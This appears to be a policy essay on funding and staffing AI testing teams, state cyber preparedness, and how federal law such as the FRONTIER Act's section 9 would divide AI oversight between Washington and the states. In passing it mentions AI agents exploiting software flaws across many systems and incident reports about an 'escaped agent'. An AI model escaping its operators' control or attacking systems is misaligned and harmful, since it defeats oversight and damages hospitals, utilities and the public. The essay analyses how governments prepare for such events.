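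Suppose a testing team has a one-in-five chance in any year of being unable to do its job because it has lost its funding, its leader or its freedom to publish. With one team, the country has no working tester 20% of the time. With two independent teams the figure falls to 4%, and with three to 0.8%. The second team therefore removes 16 percentage points of risk for $15 million, and the third removes 3.2 points for the same price. Teams four through ten would together cost $105 million and remove less than one point.

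The calculation only works if the teams fail for different reasons. Two teams that both rely on federal grants, or on the same developer's permission, could lose their funding or access at the same time. A backup team should have its own funding, its own right of access under state law, and a board that no single official can dismiss.

### Competing with developers for staff

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the British institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and that many of them turned down offers worth millions. Paying a team of 30 engineers $2 million each would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISI's appropriation. Governments can't match such pay, so they rely on people who care enough about the work to take a large pay cut for a while.

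Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described such jobs to Congress as "tours of duty". If people stay for two years and need six months to learn the job, a quarter of their paid time goes to training, and half the team leaves every year. Short stays do the most harm to long projects, such as spending five months building a test or following one developer's safeguards through several models.

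Rigid European pay scales have slowed hiring at the AI Office, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit for advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The office has still attracted some strong researchers, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions one from Google and one from the British institute. The second hire moved a specialist from one government to another and did not increase the number of people checking developers. Ten American states hiring at once would similarly draw specialists away from CAISI.

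People also move between governments, research groups and developers in ways that raise questions about loyalty. The November 2026 Carnegie report on California's frontier law, by Ziosi and others, lists 13 writers and five advisers, and its notes record new jobs for six of them. One writer went to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, both of which the law regulates. Another writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which administers the law, and the other three people went to nonprofits. Both the regulated companies and the state agency therefore hired from the group of people who know the law best. Eighteen people are too few to establish a trend, and according to the notes, the writers who moved to Anthropic and the state agency did their work on the report before they moved.

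Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would be a mistake. The White House reportedly removed Burns partly because he had worked for Anthropic, but that work also helped qualify him to test its models. Britain's approach is better. Ian Hogarth, a co-founder and now chair of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. The sale cost him a large gain, as the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion. Governments can require new staff to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year, and delay their return to the industry.

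### Other ways to close the gap

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay for a few posts | Hiring | Still far below what developers offer |
| Secondments and fellowships | Up-to-date knowledge | Short stays and divided loyalties |
| Fees on developers | Steady money | The agency may come to depend on a few payers |
| Shared laboratories | Use of scarce people and equipment | One failure affects every member |
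| Public computing power | Independence from developers' credits | Expensive and soon outdated |

A pending Senate bill, S. 3952, would let outside fellows work temporarily at the federal center, under rules to protect sensitive research, and would extend until 2035 a special authority to hire technical experts, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). For testing, fellows from universities and nonprofits are a safer choice than developers' employees, who shouldn't see a rival's unreleased model. But a developer's engineer on loan for six months could teach the government a lot about how companies monitor their agents.

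New York has gone furthest with fees. Under the RAISE Act, its Department of Financial Services can charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them, as it already does with virtual-currency companies. Perkins Coie says the department may bill those companies only for what it spends regulating them, in proportions its superintendent considers fair. If the new office costs $10 million a year and one developer earns half of the covered revenue, that developer might pay $5 million, a very small expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

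Fees can give companies influence over an agency if they can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision got nearly all its income from the lenders it oversaw, and those lenders could switch agencies. Countrywide chose it as its supervisor in 2007. This danger is smaller in New York, because a developer that sells there can't pick another state regulator. New York's office would still need a reserve, because it could lose half its budget if its largest payer withdrew from the state.

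States can also share information and facilities. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential AI safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would save each state from building its own system. A shared laboratory would save more, because secure rooms and computing power are expensive and one state's team would use them only part of the time.

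### CalCompute and the price of computing power

Testers need computing power that developers don't control. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied the computing credits. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to twice that in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict of interest is limited because the lab's main job is to detect biological threats, but a body that tests those companies' models should not accept the same terms.

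California is planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford commercial rates. Under SB 53, the California Government Operations Agency must send the legislature a plan for the cluster by January 1, 2027. In November, Newsom's expert panel suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding the cluster during his campaign.

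The surcharge wouldn't raise much. If six developers each pay $5 million a year for audits, a 10% surcharge brings in $3 million. At $3 an hour to rent an advanced chip, that pays for a million hours, or about 114 chips running all year. Those hours would cover seven investigations like METR's, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. To raise $100 million at the same rate, developers would have to spend $1 billion a year on audits.

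The surcharge would also discourage careful audits. A developer that buys a more thorough audit would pay a larger surcharge, and one that avoids audits would pay nothing unless California made them compulsory, as the panel also recommends. A charge based on a developer's revenue or its own use of computing power would raise more money without this effect.

A national computing cluster would serve more people. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a center to widen researchers' access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). State testers could use such a facility if they had a guaranteed share. Without a guarantee, a federal administration that disliked a state's findings could cut off its computing power, and the state team would no longer work as a backup.

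### How nuclear regulators train the states

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has spent decades helping states do work that requires expertise they wouldn't develop alone. It regulates power reactors itself, but about 40 states have agreements with it to license and inspect most other users of radioactive material, such as cancer clinics and companies that use radioactive gauges to check welds.

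State inspectors can take the same courses as the commission's own staff, many of them at its training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee. They learn how to measure radiation, review a license application and inspect a site. Every four or five years, a team of federal staff and regulators from other states reviews each program. The team checks whether the state has enough trained people, inspects on time and handles incidents well. It also goes out with state inspectors to watch them work. The commission learns which programs are weak, and states get help before they fail.

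An AI training program for state employees could be cheap. If each of the 50 states sent four employees for two weeks of training a year, in classes of 20, the program would need ten classes and 20 weeks of teaching. Three full-time instructors, at $500,000 each, could teach the classes and keep the material current for $1.5 million a year, a tenth of the cost of one testing team. The 200 graduates could read a national evaluation critically, spot what an incident report leaves out, and test a chatbot before their state buys it, though they couldn't test a frontier model for weapons risks.

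A course on AI agents could be out of date within six months, much sooner than one on radiation physics, so state staff would need short updates throughout the year. The nuclear commission also has thousands of employees, whereas three instructors would be a tenth of CAISI's staff if it has 30. CAISI could reasonably refuse to provide them until Congress paid for them. The commission's reviews of state programs would be harder to copy than its courses, because there is no agreement yet on what a good state AI program looks like.

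### Hospitals, utilities and emergency services

Some attacks will get through however well governments oversee developers, and the damage will be local. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on October 22, 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use. In Britain, 32 government services went down temporarily. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that the country's cybersecurity center worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to limit the harm.

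A national center is well placed to do that part because it can talk to the developer and warn everyone at once. Someone must then repair each system. If a county has two technicians and 40 affected systems, and each repair takes three hours, the work will take the two of them seven and a half working days. An AI agent might need only hours to find the systems they haven't repaired.

A cyberattack on one hospital can strain others nearby. In 2021 ransomware disrupted Scripps Health, a hospital group in San Diego, for about a month. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that two nearby emergency departments outside the group received 35% more patients by ambulance during the attack, and that the median wait rose by nearly half. A hospital won't consider its neighbors' patients when deciding how much to spend on backups, so a state has good reason to set minimum standards and organize joint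 drills. Water systems often have even fewer technicians than hospitals. When hackers took over a control device at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, workers kept the water running by switching to manual controls.

States can pool the specialists that counties and hospitals can't afford. New York's Joint Security Operations Center offers cyber protection to every county in the state, according to Government Technology. If a state has 60 counties, each with a 5% chance of a serious attack in a given year, it should expect three attacks a year. If each attack takes three weeks to clean up, one team of ten can handle them all and spend most of the year on prevention. Giving every county its own team of ten would take 600 people.

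That saving disappears if many counties are attacked at once. AI agents that exploit one flaw could hit 30 counties in a week, and the state team could help only a few of them. Other states may not send help, because they could be under attack too. So each hospital, water plant and emergency call center must also be able to work without its network for several days, with paper records, manual controls, and backups that an intruder can't reach.

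Federal support has become less dependable. For years the federal government helped fund a nonprofit center that gave state and local governments free warnings about cyberattacks. It ended that funding in September 2025, and the center began charging a membership fee, which the smallest towns are least likely to pay.

For most states, local preparedness is a better use of new money than a testing team. A network technician might cost $150,000 a year, so the $15 million for 30 model testers would pay for 100 technicians. The emergency management agencies of California and Illinois already coordinate hospitals and utilities in a disaster and also receive developers' incident reports. If those agencies hire people who understand both disaster coordination and the incident reports, a report about an escaped agent can reach a hospital's technicians the same day.

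## Writing the boundary between national and state authority

States can pool technicians and run emergency drills in their hospitals without Congress's approval, but federal law can override their rules for AI developers. Congress has divided authority over dangerous products between the federal government and the states many times, and its statutes contain six main designs that an AI law could use.

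| Design | Precedent | Who supervises | First signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Medical devices | A federal agency alone | Injuries that no state had the power to prevent |
| Floor with approved state programs | Workplace safety | Federal agency, through yearly reviews | Missed inspections, then accidents |
| Waiver for one state, which others may copy | Vehicle emissions | Federal agency, one waiver at a time | Waivers that come and go with each administration |
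| Handover by agreement | Nuclear materials | Federal commission, through reviews every four or five years | Overdue inspections and empty posts |
| National rule with state enforcement | Food labels | Federal agency writes the rule; courts hear the suits | Violations that no government challenges |
| Expiry date | Taxes on internet access | Congress | Routine renewals, or a lapse with nothing to follow |

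### How the six designs have worked

After a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women, Congress put medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration in 1976 and generally barred states from adding safety requirements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this ban also blocks most lawsuits over the design of devices that passed the agency's most demanding review, though in 1996 it had allowed a suit over a device that had gone through a much lighter one. The ban therefore applies most broadly to the devices the agency reviews most closely. It also leaves nobody to make up for the agency's mistakes, because a state that suspects a defect can't order more tests.

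A 1970 law lets a state run its own workplace safety program if it is at least as effective as the federal one, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico have programs that cover private employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration reviews each program every year and can take back enforcement. The reviews don't catch every problem. In 1991, a fire at a chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, many of them trapped behind locked doors. The state had not inspected the plant in 11 years. Federal officials then resumed some enforcement in North Carolina.

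A state needs federal approval to use this floor. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Illinois, which had no approved program, could not set its own rules for a hazard that a federal standard already covered. An AI law on this model could let Illinois keep its annual audit, but only after a federal official found the audit good enough.

Congress allows two emission standards for cars, the federal one and California's. It overrode state emission rules in 1967 but let California, which already had its own, apply for waivers. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's rules if they copy them exactly. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers came to accept two standards but would not accept more. A federal AI law could similarly let California keep SB 53 and let other states copy it, though Illinois would lose its audit requirement unless California adopted one too.

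This design proved weak in 2025, when Congress canceled three of California's waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Congress used a law for overturning recent agency rules by simple majority, although the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that a waiver isn't such a rule. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day. States that had copied the California rules lost them too. An AI waiver would be safer if the statute itself granted it for a fixed term.

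A national body can hand over a job one state at a time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with nuclear materials. Since 1959, governors have been able to request an agreement for their state. If the commission finds the state's program adequate and compatible with its own, it stops regulating the materials that the agreement covers in that state. It can put a weak program on probation, as it did with Georgia's in 2013, or end the agreement. For AI, this arrangement would suit work that states could learn to do well, such as checking how hospitals use a model.

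Both federal and state governments enforce national food labeling rules. In the late 1980s, manufacturers facing a wave of state labeling bills asked Congress to override them. The first Bush administration was skeptical of the idea until legislators wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. A state can sue in federal court after giving the Food and Drug Administration 30 days' notice, unless the agency has already acted. Congress can also weaken protection with a national labeling rule. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it.

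Any of these designs can include an expiry date, but a temporary ceiling may not end on schedule. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Companies that benefit from a ceiling will lobby to renew it, and states may have lost the staff and habits they would need to regulate again.

### The division in the European Union

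Under the EU's AI Act, member states can't add their own restrictions on developing or selling AI unless the act allows it, even for products they supervise themselves. The act explicitly lets them keep or pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

The EU also has a procedure for disagreements between enforcers. If one country restricts a dangerous AI product, the other countries and the European Commission have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If nobody objects, the other countries have to take similar action. This prevents one national authority from setting policy for the whole market alone, and it quickly extends well-founded restrictions to the other countries.

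The EU has more trouble with a country that does too little. The AI Act required every member state to name its enforcement authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed the date. The Commission can sue such a country, but the case can take years, and the Commission lacks the American workplace agency's power to send in its own inspectors. Because the AI Office supervises models directly, this weakness affects oversight of particular uses of AI more than oversight of catastrophic risks.

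### From the Senate vote to the floor proposal

The American dispute began with a proposal for a ceiling that had no federal rules beneath it.

| Date | Action | What it meant for state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium | They stay in force |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal grants |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | A request that Congress override many of them |
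| June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft of the Great American AI Act | A three-year freeze on laws about developing models |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal | A claim that some already conflict with federal law |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | A ceiling on three subjects |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan's outline | A floor |

The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. According to Bullock, its supporters then renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new broadband money, but it still lost almost every vote in the Senate. In November, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

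Executive Order 14365, which followed in December, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* objected to a draft of the order because the Justice Department normally argues preemption after Congress has set a standard, and Congress had set none. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that no president or agency can cancel a state law on its own. The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal relied on the narrower theory that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group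 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration's threats affected states even without a court ruling. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the laws it considered onerous. In Utah, Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier safety bill that cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

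The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan was the first serious offer of federal rules in exchange for preemption. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, and its transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. The Business Software Alliance and another industry group supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO labor federation and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the freeze.

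Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption would do more harm than the framework would do good. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the freeze could have displaced a state chatbot rule that a company could obey only by retraining its model.

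The sponsors narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, then backed the bill, according to *ICYMI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Since Trahan's November outline, the two sponsors have disagreed on the main question. Her version would set a federal floor and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its own successors, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

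Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, so they will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. A floor may therefore be as hard to enact as a ceiling was. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually acts when the industry fears additional state laws more than a single federal rule. Each state that passes a frontier law in 2027 could bring the industry closer to that point.

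### What section 9 would displace

Fu and Phillips-Robins agree with Bullock that a federal law should override state rules only on matters the federal law itself regulates. For example, if Congress creates a federal transparency duty, it could override state transparency laws but should leave state rules on self-driving cars in place. Past federal laws have mostly followed this principle. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating fares and routes without adding much federal regulation to replace state rules, but even it left states free to deal with airport zoning and lost luggage.

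Section 9 comes much closer to this principle than the moratorium did, though it still doesn't match it perfectly. It covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and the bill sets federal rules for all three. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own agencies' purchases.

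One problem is that Section 9 has no delayed starting date, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after enactment. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that day, and developers would have no federal framework duty until July 1, 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Congress could make this change by adding one sentence to the bill.

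A second gap concerns smaller models. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model, and its incident-reporting clause covers any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state might therefore be unable to make a company report the theft of a small but dangerous biology model, even though no federal rule would require it. The gap could widen, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal rules to them.

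The word "new" is also unclear. The section says no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations". California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. But Rep. Lori Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, and the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them suggests the same. Congress should name the laws it means to displace.

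The introduced bill's preemption does not expire. Section 9 sets no end date, and Trahan's summary mentions none. Keith reported that Fiefia, at a panel in December, criticized the bill for a three-year preemption period, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". That period was in the June draft. Although the introduced bill preempts fewer subjects, his objection applies more strongly to it because its preemption would last until Congress changed it.

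### Testing three state laws

Three hypothetical state laws show how much the wording of the boundary matters. One requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, a day sooner than the FRONTIER Act would require. Another lets a governor order a dangerous model shut down. The third requires companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves.

| State law | June draft | Section 9 | November floor |
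|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour incident report | Falls for incidents during development; less clear after release | Falls | Stands, if officials or courts consider it more protective |
| Shutdown power | Falls for training; probably stands for released models | Unclear | Probably stands |
| Chatbot rule for minors | Unclear if obeying it requires retraining | Stands | Stands |

Section 9 bars new duties to report incidents to any government, so it would displace the state's 48-hour report. The state's stricter deadline makes no difference. If the federal rule were only a floor, the state could keep its deadline, and the developer would have to report to the state one day before it had to report to the federal government.

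Section 9 would not block the chatbot rule, because the rule isn't about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, and because the bill expressly protects state laws that shield minors from harmful uses of AI. Section 9 could therefore block only part of a state bill. It would have blocked the public safety plan and incident reports required by Fiefia's Utah proposal, but allowed the proposal's child protection plan.

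The shutdown power is the hard case because section 9 neither lists shutdown orders among the subjects closed to states nor protects them. The clause making section 8 the exclusive route for emergency orders binds only federal officials, so on the text alone, a state could still give its governor a shutdown power.

But it would lose much of what makes the power useful. California's November proposals combine a shutdown power with tested switch-off plans, licensed evaluators and proof of compliance. Section 9 would probably block any requirement that developers disclose the plans or have outsiders check them, and it expressly blocks any requirement that they get certification or approval before training or releasing a model. The governor could order a halt but would have fewer ways to learn that one was necessary.

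A court might also strike down the order itself, even though section 9 doesn't mention it. Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a state law is invalid if it obstructs Congress's aims. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit against Honda over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. A developer could argue that Congress likewise chose a deliberate balance in section 8, with hearings, time limits and a duty to lift orders once the danger passes. The state could reply that Congress listed the subjects states may not regulate and left this one out. In 2011 the Court allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt because preserving the carmaker's choice was not an important federal aim.

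The state's reason for acting could also matter. Courts have read federal nuclear law as barring state rules based on radiation safety. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reason was economic. A state that shut down a model to prevent a catastrophe would be acting for the purpose section 8 covers.

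States could still sue to stop a model. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws, including the public nuisance law that California is using against OpenAI, and a judge in such a case can order a company to change its testing. But a lawsuit is slower than an emergency order and can't replace one when agents are already attacking other systems.

Congress should settle the question explicitly. It could let a state halt a model within the state's jurisdiction for ten days and require the Secretary of Commerce to decide within those ten days whether to extend the order nationally. The Secretary would then have to respond to the state's evidence, and one state could not keep a model offline for long. A ban on state shutdown orders would also be clearer than silence, but it would leave no backup if the Secretary refused to act.

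### State attorneys general as federal enforcers

The FRONTIER Act borrows from food labeling by letting state attorneys general enforce federal rules. Those who opt in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and for court orders requiring compliance. This would provide more enforcers than the Justice Department could alone. Since a developer usually has one framework for the whole country, one state's successful suit could improve that framework for everyone.

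The federal government would still control the outcome. Under the bill's rules for verification, a state must normally notify the US attorney general before suing, and the attorney general can join the case. If the federal government has already sued over a violation, states can't sue the same developer over it. If the federal government sues after a state does, the state's case stops and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

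This arrangement prevents duplicate penalties, but it could also protect a favored company. Suppose a state seeks $60 million from a developer that blocked its verifier for 60 days. The federal government could file its own suit, settle for $2 million and have the court dismiss the case permanently, which would probably end the state's claim. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the state object before a judge approves the settlement.

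Opting in would not help a state respond to an emergency, because only the US attorney general could sue to enforce a section 8 order, and only in federal court in Washington, D.C. It also would not let a state correct weak federal rules, because under a ceiling the state can enforce only what the Under Secretary has written.

### Conflicting rules and lost protection

The best argument for one national standard is that companies may otherwise face rules they can't follow at the same time. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association gave an example from online safety, where some rules require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States could also define AI products differently, so a company might not know which of its services a law covered. Supporters of preemption also argue that differing state laws will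 benefit foreign rivals. Houchin said that America should not fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is a poor guide to what section 9 would save.

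For frontier developers, the cost of differing rules is probably modest. Suppose complying with the first state's law costs $2 million a year, and each of 19 more states adds $1 million because its forms and definitions differ. The total is $21 million, or 4.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If the other states use the same forms and definitions and only shorten deadlines or add a test, and each adds $100,000, the total is $3.9 million. Common definitions would therefore remove most of the cost and still let states be stricter.

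The states' strongest argument is that a ceiling stays in place even when the federal government stops doing its part. If a president who disliked the FRONTIER Act left the Under Secretary's post empty, nobody would write the minimum requirements, license verifiers or review redactions, and states could not step in. This fear is realistic after a year in which the administration removed CAISI's director and restricted its publications. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies accountable while Congress is stalled.

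At the December panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted that federal legislation could bring consistency. He wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve only direct conflicts. Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His division fits the spillover test and is close to the one in section 9, except that it leaves gaps and has no expiry date.

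States would also benefit from a good federal law. Bullock points out that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, because California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal department with power to set minimum standards could demand more. States would benefit only if the department used that power, so Congress could make the ceiling conditional. If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for the minimum requirements, or if no verifier held a license after two years, state laws on that subject would apply again. The Commerce Department's missed deadline under the executive order shows why such a clause would be useful.

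### Letting companies choose a charter

Hodges and Cochrane (2025), in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, propose optional charters for consumer-facing frontier AI to reduce conflicts without imposing one rule. Congress would let both the federal government and the states issue them. A chartered company would get some protection from lawsuits if it met the issuer's standards on matters such as transparency and child safety. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose conflicting rules on the subjects the charter covered. Companies without a charter would still follow each state's law.

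The proposal's strength is that it lets governments experiment while giving each company one set of rules. Governments could try different approaches to disputed subjects, such as political bias or payments to people whose work a model was trained on, and companies could leave a badly designed scheme. Hodges and Cochrane recognize that states might compete by being lenient and would add minimum federal protections to prevent it.

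For catastrophic risk, safety would depend almost entirely on those minimum protections. A charter lets a company choose its supervisor, as Countrywide did before the financial crisis, and if the company chose a lenient one, people in other states would bear most of the harm. A federal minimum strict enough to prevent this would leave companies little to choose between. Charters are more promising for products whose faults customers can see, provided that California could still protect its own residents from a local danger that a Texas charter didn't address.

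### Who decides which law is stricter

To set a floor, Trahan's outline needs a way to tell whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require reports within 48 hours but only when someone is injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. The state's deadline would be stricter but its coverage narrower, so a court comparing the two laws as a whole could reasonably decide either way.

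Comparing state and federal laws one duty at a time works better. The developer would report injuries to the state within 48 hours and every loss of control to the federal government within 72. It can obey both laws, so there is no need to cancel either. Congress would have to displace a state duty only if that duty made compliance with federal law impossible or repeated a federal duty without adding protection.

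Someone would still have to decide the close cases. If judges decide them, a developer may challenge every new state law, and a ruling could take years. Under the workplace safety model, an agency approves state rules in advance, which is faster, but an agency hostile to state regulation could refuse. A better rule would give the Under Secretary 90 days to object in writing, keep the state law in force in the meantime, and let either side appeal to a court.

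The statute could also limit how state laws differ. States would use the federal definitions and reporting form, but could shorten a deadline, cover more incidents or require more frequent audits. If three states then set deadlines of 24, 48 and 72 hours, a developer could satisfy all of them with one report within 24 hours.
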